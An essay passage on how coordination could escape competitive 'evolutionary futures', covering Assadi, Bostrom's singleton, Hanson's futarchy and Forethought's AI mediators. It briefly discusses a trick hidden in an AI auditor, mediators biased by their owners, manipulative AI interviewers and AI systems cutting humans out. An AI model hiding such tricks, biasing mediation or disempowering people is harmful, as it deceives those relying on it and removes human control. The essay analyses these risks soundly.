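The philosophical case for such tools depends on how much competition shapes the future when people do not coordinate. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023) defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so there were more of them and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everybody became a farmer without anyone deciding that this should happen.

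Competition seems to leave modern societies some freedom to choose their technologies. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks probably makes them less competitive, yet these countries have survived. He argues that technology currently changes too fast for competition to eliminate practices that are only slightly disadvantageous, but that competition would have time to eliminate them if progress ever stopped.

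He describes three ways to avoid an evolutionary future. A world government could ban advantageous practices that people do not want. Strong coordination among many parties could do the same without a central ruler. In the 1970s, for example, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot every day. They policed the system themselves. The third way is a defensive advantage so strong that a group can ignore its rivals, as the people of the Andaman Islands could before ships were able to reach them.

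If at least one of these conditions is necessary, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three are missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

With invented probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, the result is about 34%. Assadi concludes that only someone very confident that at least one of the conditions will be met can dismiss the danger. That is correct, but moderate confidence in each condition is enough to justify high confidence that at least one will be met. Someone who gives each condition a 63% chance, even if the earlier ones fail, should put the chance that all three will fail at about 5%. However, the conditions could fail for a common reason. Great powers that distrust each other too much to form a world government will probably also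 find it hard to coordinate in other ways.

Assadi gives several reasons why technology might make coordination easier. Leaders sometimes misjudge what they are starting, as they did in 1914, and AI advisers might correct them. Rivals also hide information that would help them reach a deal. For example, the United States cannot easily prove that its nuclear forces would survive an attack without revealing information that would help an enemy find them. A zero-knowledge proof might someday let it prove this while keeping that information secret.

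Promises between states are hard to enforce. Assadi cites a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries joining an environmental treaty should deposit money, which they lose if they break the treaty. A deposit would change the second version of the five-actor example, in which carrying on was always 1 better than pausing. If each actor deposits 2 and forfeits it for carrying on, pausing becomes better by 1, whatever the others do. Deposits also make reliable checking more valuable, because if inspectors catch only some offenders, the expected loss is 2 times the chance of being caught, and pausing is better only when that chance is above one half.

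Rivals might even build robots together to enforce a treaty, but the software could contain hidden tricks. Assadi gives the example of a 2015 programming contest in which entrants had to write code for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked honest to expert readers but secretly cheated. The winning program changed how much of the data it analysed, so that an object containing very little nuclear material passed as a warhead. A country using it could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Someone could hide a similar trick in an AI auditor, which is far harder to read than a short program. Assadi therefore thinks it is too early to be sure that technology will favour openness over deception.

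People's wishes might also become more alike. As people get richer, they may have less reason to fight over what others own. Some political disputes also come from different beliefs about facts, and better research could settle these. Research could settle more of the dispute about teenagers and social media, for example, than of the dispute about contraceptives.

### The singleton

The most extreme form of coordination is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He explains in *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) that the agency must be able to prevent threats to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. The agency could be an elected world government, a dictatorship or an AI system.

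A singleton could enforce almost any limit on a technology, because no foreign country would be left to host a banned app or break a treaty. The definition doesn't specify whether people living under a singleton have any say in its decisions. They might have more collective control than ever if they elected it, but they would have none under a dictator.

A bad singleton might also be very hard to remove. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that people in a totalitarian world state would have no outside country to compare it with. Such a state could stagnate without falling behind other countries. Assadi suggests that promoting coordination among many parties may be more promising than promoting world government. Limits on phones or contraceptives would not need a singleton, because they can work country by country.

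### Hanson's plans for steering culture

Robin Hanson wants better government mainly as a cure for cultural drift. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he proposes steering cultural change deliberately instead of leaving it to accident. People would have to learn how to manage a culture, build governments that achieve the goals they are given, and come to care more about whether their culture survives and spreads. He considers the last the hardest.

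One form of government he suggests is futarchy, which he invented. Voters choose a measure of success, and speculators bet on which policies would raise it. Before deciding on a night-time curfew for social media, a country would open two markets, one to predict the measure if the curfew passed and one to predict it if the curfew failed. The government would adopt the curfew if the first prediction was higher, and would cancel the bets in the market for whichever option it rejected. A few cryptocurrency projects make decisions this way, but no country does.

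The prices can mislead. Suppose parliament would pass the curfew only if teenagers' health had already become much worse. Speculators would then predict poor health under the curfew, even if they thought it would help.

Hanson's *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, on Overcoming Bias, recommends giving perhaps 30% of the weight in the measure used to judge policies to a distant goal that people might treat as sacred, such as the date when a million people live in space. A collapse of civilisation would delay that date, so speculators would favour policies that prevent one. The other 70% would go to things like peace, income and leisure.

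The choice of weights could decide whether contraceptives are restricted. Suppose speculators think that a restriction would raise the score for the distant goal by 10, because a larger population would reach it sooner, and lower the score for everyday life by 4. If the distant goal has a weight of 30% and everyday life 70%, the total rises by 0.2 and the restriction passes. If the weights are 25% and 75%, the total falls by 0.5 and the restriction fails. Few voters choosing between those weights would realise that they were deciding about contraceptives.

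Hanson concedes that futarchy might fail, since even experts know little about how to change a culture. He would start with companies, where speculators could bet on how particular policies affect a firm's culture and share price. He says that firms last less than 20 years on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, mostly because their cultures go bad, and that two thirds of their attempts to change culture fail. A reader of the post's simpler explanation is that firms in the index have usually been lucky and their luck runs out. If so, managing culture better would save fewer of them than Hanson expects.

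Hanson's other suggestion requires much less from voters. Most people object to letting markets run more of human life, but in Overcoming Bias' *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he observes that they seem more willing to let markets run the world of AI. If AI systems did most of the work and competed hard, those with badly adapted habits would lose business and disappear, and cultural drift would end. Hanson thinks people could prevent this by loving AI systems so much that they protect them from competition, or by fearing them so much that they pass laws to keep them aligned with human culture.

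This plan would end drift without giving people control. Competition would determine which cultures survived, so the result could be an evolutionary future in Assadi's sense. A reader of Hanson's post objects that the most obvious adaptation for such AI systems would be to cut humans out, which could quickly lead to gradual disempowerment. The laws that Hanson regards as an obstacle are among the few ways people would have of deciding what the AI economy was for. Hanson acknowledges that most possible solutions to drift offer "little conscious collective control", though he makes an exception for futarchy with a sacred goal.

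### Collusion and coercion

A system that helps 20 families agree could also help 20 landlords raise rents. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents, alleging that landlords gave it confidential data and used its advice to avoid competing with one another. Forethought itself warns that such systems could aid price-fixing, criminal gangs and coups. Better ways to make binding promises also make threats more believable, and Forethought fears a race to extort others by committing to harm them unless they comply.

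Forethought replies that the benefits are very large and that the rest of society could use the same tools to organise against such groups. Small groups with a clear common interest already coordinate fairly well, so large, scattered groups may have more to gain. But running many AI delegates costs money, and Forethought expects wealthy users to get them first unless governments or charities help everyone else.

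It also argues that careful people should start building these tools early because somebody will almost certainly build them anyway. This is an odd argument for a project meant to increase collective control, because it assumes that nobody can control the tools. A better reply is that some of the tools are much safer than others. A cartel would gain a great deal from a mediator that keeps everything secret but little from one that works in the open. Governments could encourage open mediators and require a licence for secret ones.

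### Power for whoever runs the tools

An AI mediator would control which agreements people consider, much as an Amish bishop controls which questions reach a vote. In the Instagram example, a limit covering ten families would satisfy everyone who joined it, as would one covering 20. If the mediator proposed the smaller limit, no parent would know that the larger one was possible, because only the mediator has seen all the answers. Instagram's owner would have a reason to build a mediator that did this, and an AI company would have a similar reason to bias a mediator used in talks about pausing AI.

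Parents could guard against this by giving the same answers to a second mediator from another supplier, or by having the first publish the numbers without names. Countries could insist on inspecting the code, although the warhead contest shows that experts who do so can still miss a trick hidden in it. Forethought proposes "charter tech", which would examine an organisation's rules for ways somebody could seize or abuse power. It adds that the tool must be widely available, because a plotter could also use it to find weaknesses to exploit.

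AI tools could also help hold people in power to account. Forethought suggests that an oversight body let AI systems compare an institution's private records with its public claims. It mentions the British Post Office, which relied on a faulty computer system in hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. Comparing its records with its claims earlier might have stopped many of them. Institutions with something to hide would resist such checks, so a law would probably have to require them.

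### What people should want

Even an honest mediator needs to know what people want. Forethought suggests that an AI delegate could learn this partly from a person's browsing history and social media posts. If a student spent three hours a day on TikTok, her delegate might conclude that she wanted more of it. But her behaviour would not show whether she was in a collective trap and would prefer that nobody used the app.

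Asking her directly would avoid that mistake, and Forethought recommends interviews too. But she may sincerely want something because using a product has made her want it, and an AI interviewer could influence her answers by how it phrased its questions. Forethought also hopes that AI will help people reflect on moral questions. That might help them notice how their wishes arose, but they would still have to decide which wishes to keep.

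A temporary agreement would let people judge from experience. The 20 families could try the limit for a year and then answer the mediator's questions again, knowing what both arrangements were like. Their children could answer as well, since an AI system could easily interview 20 more people. The families could not run such a trial for a technology that changes when people marry or how many children they have, because they could not live through the same years again under the other arrangement.
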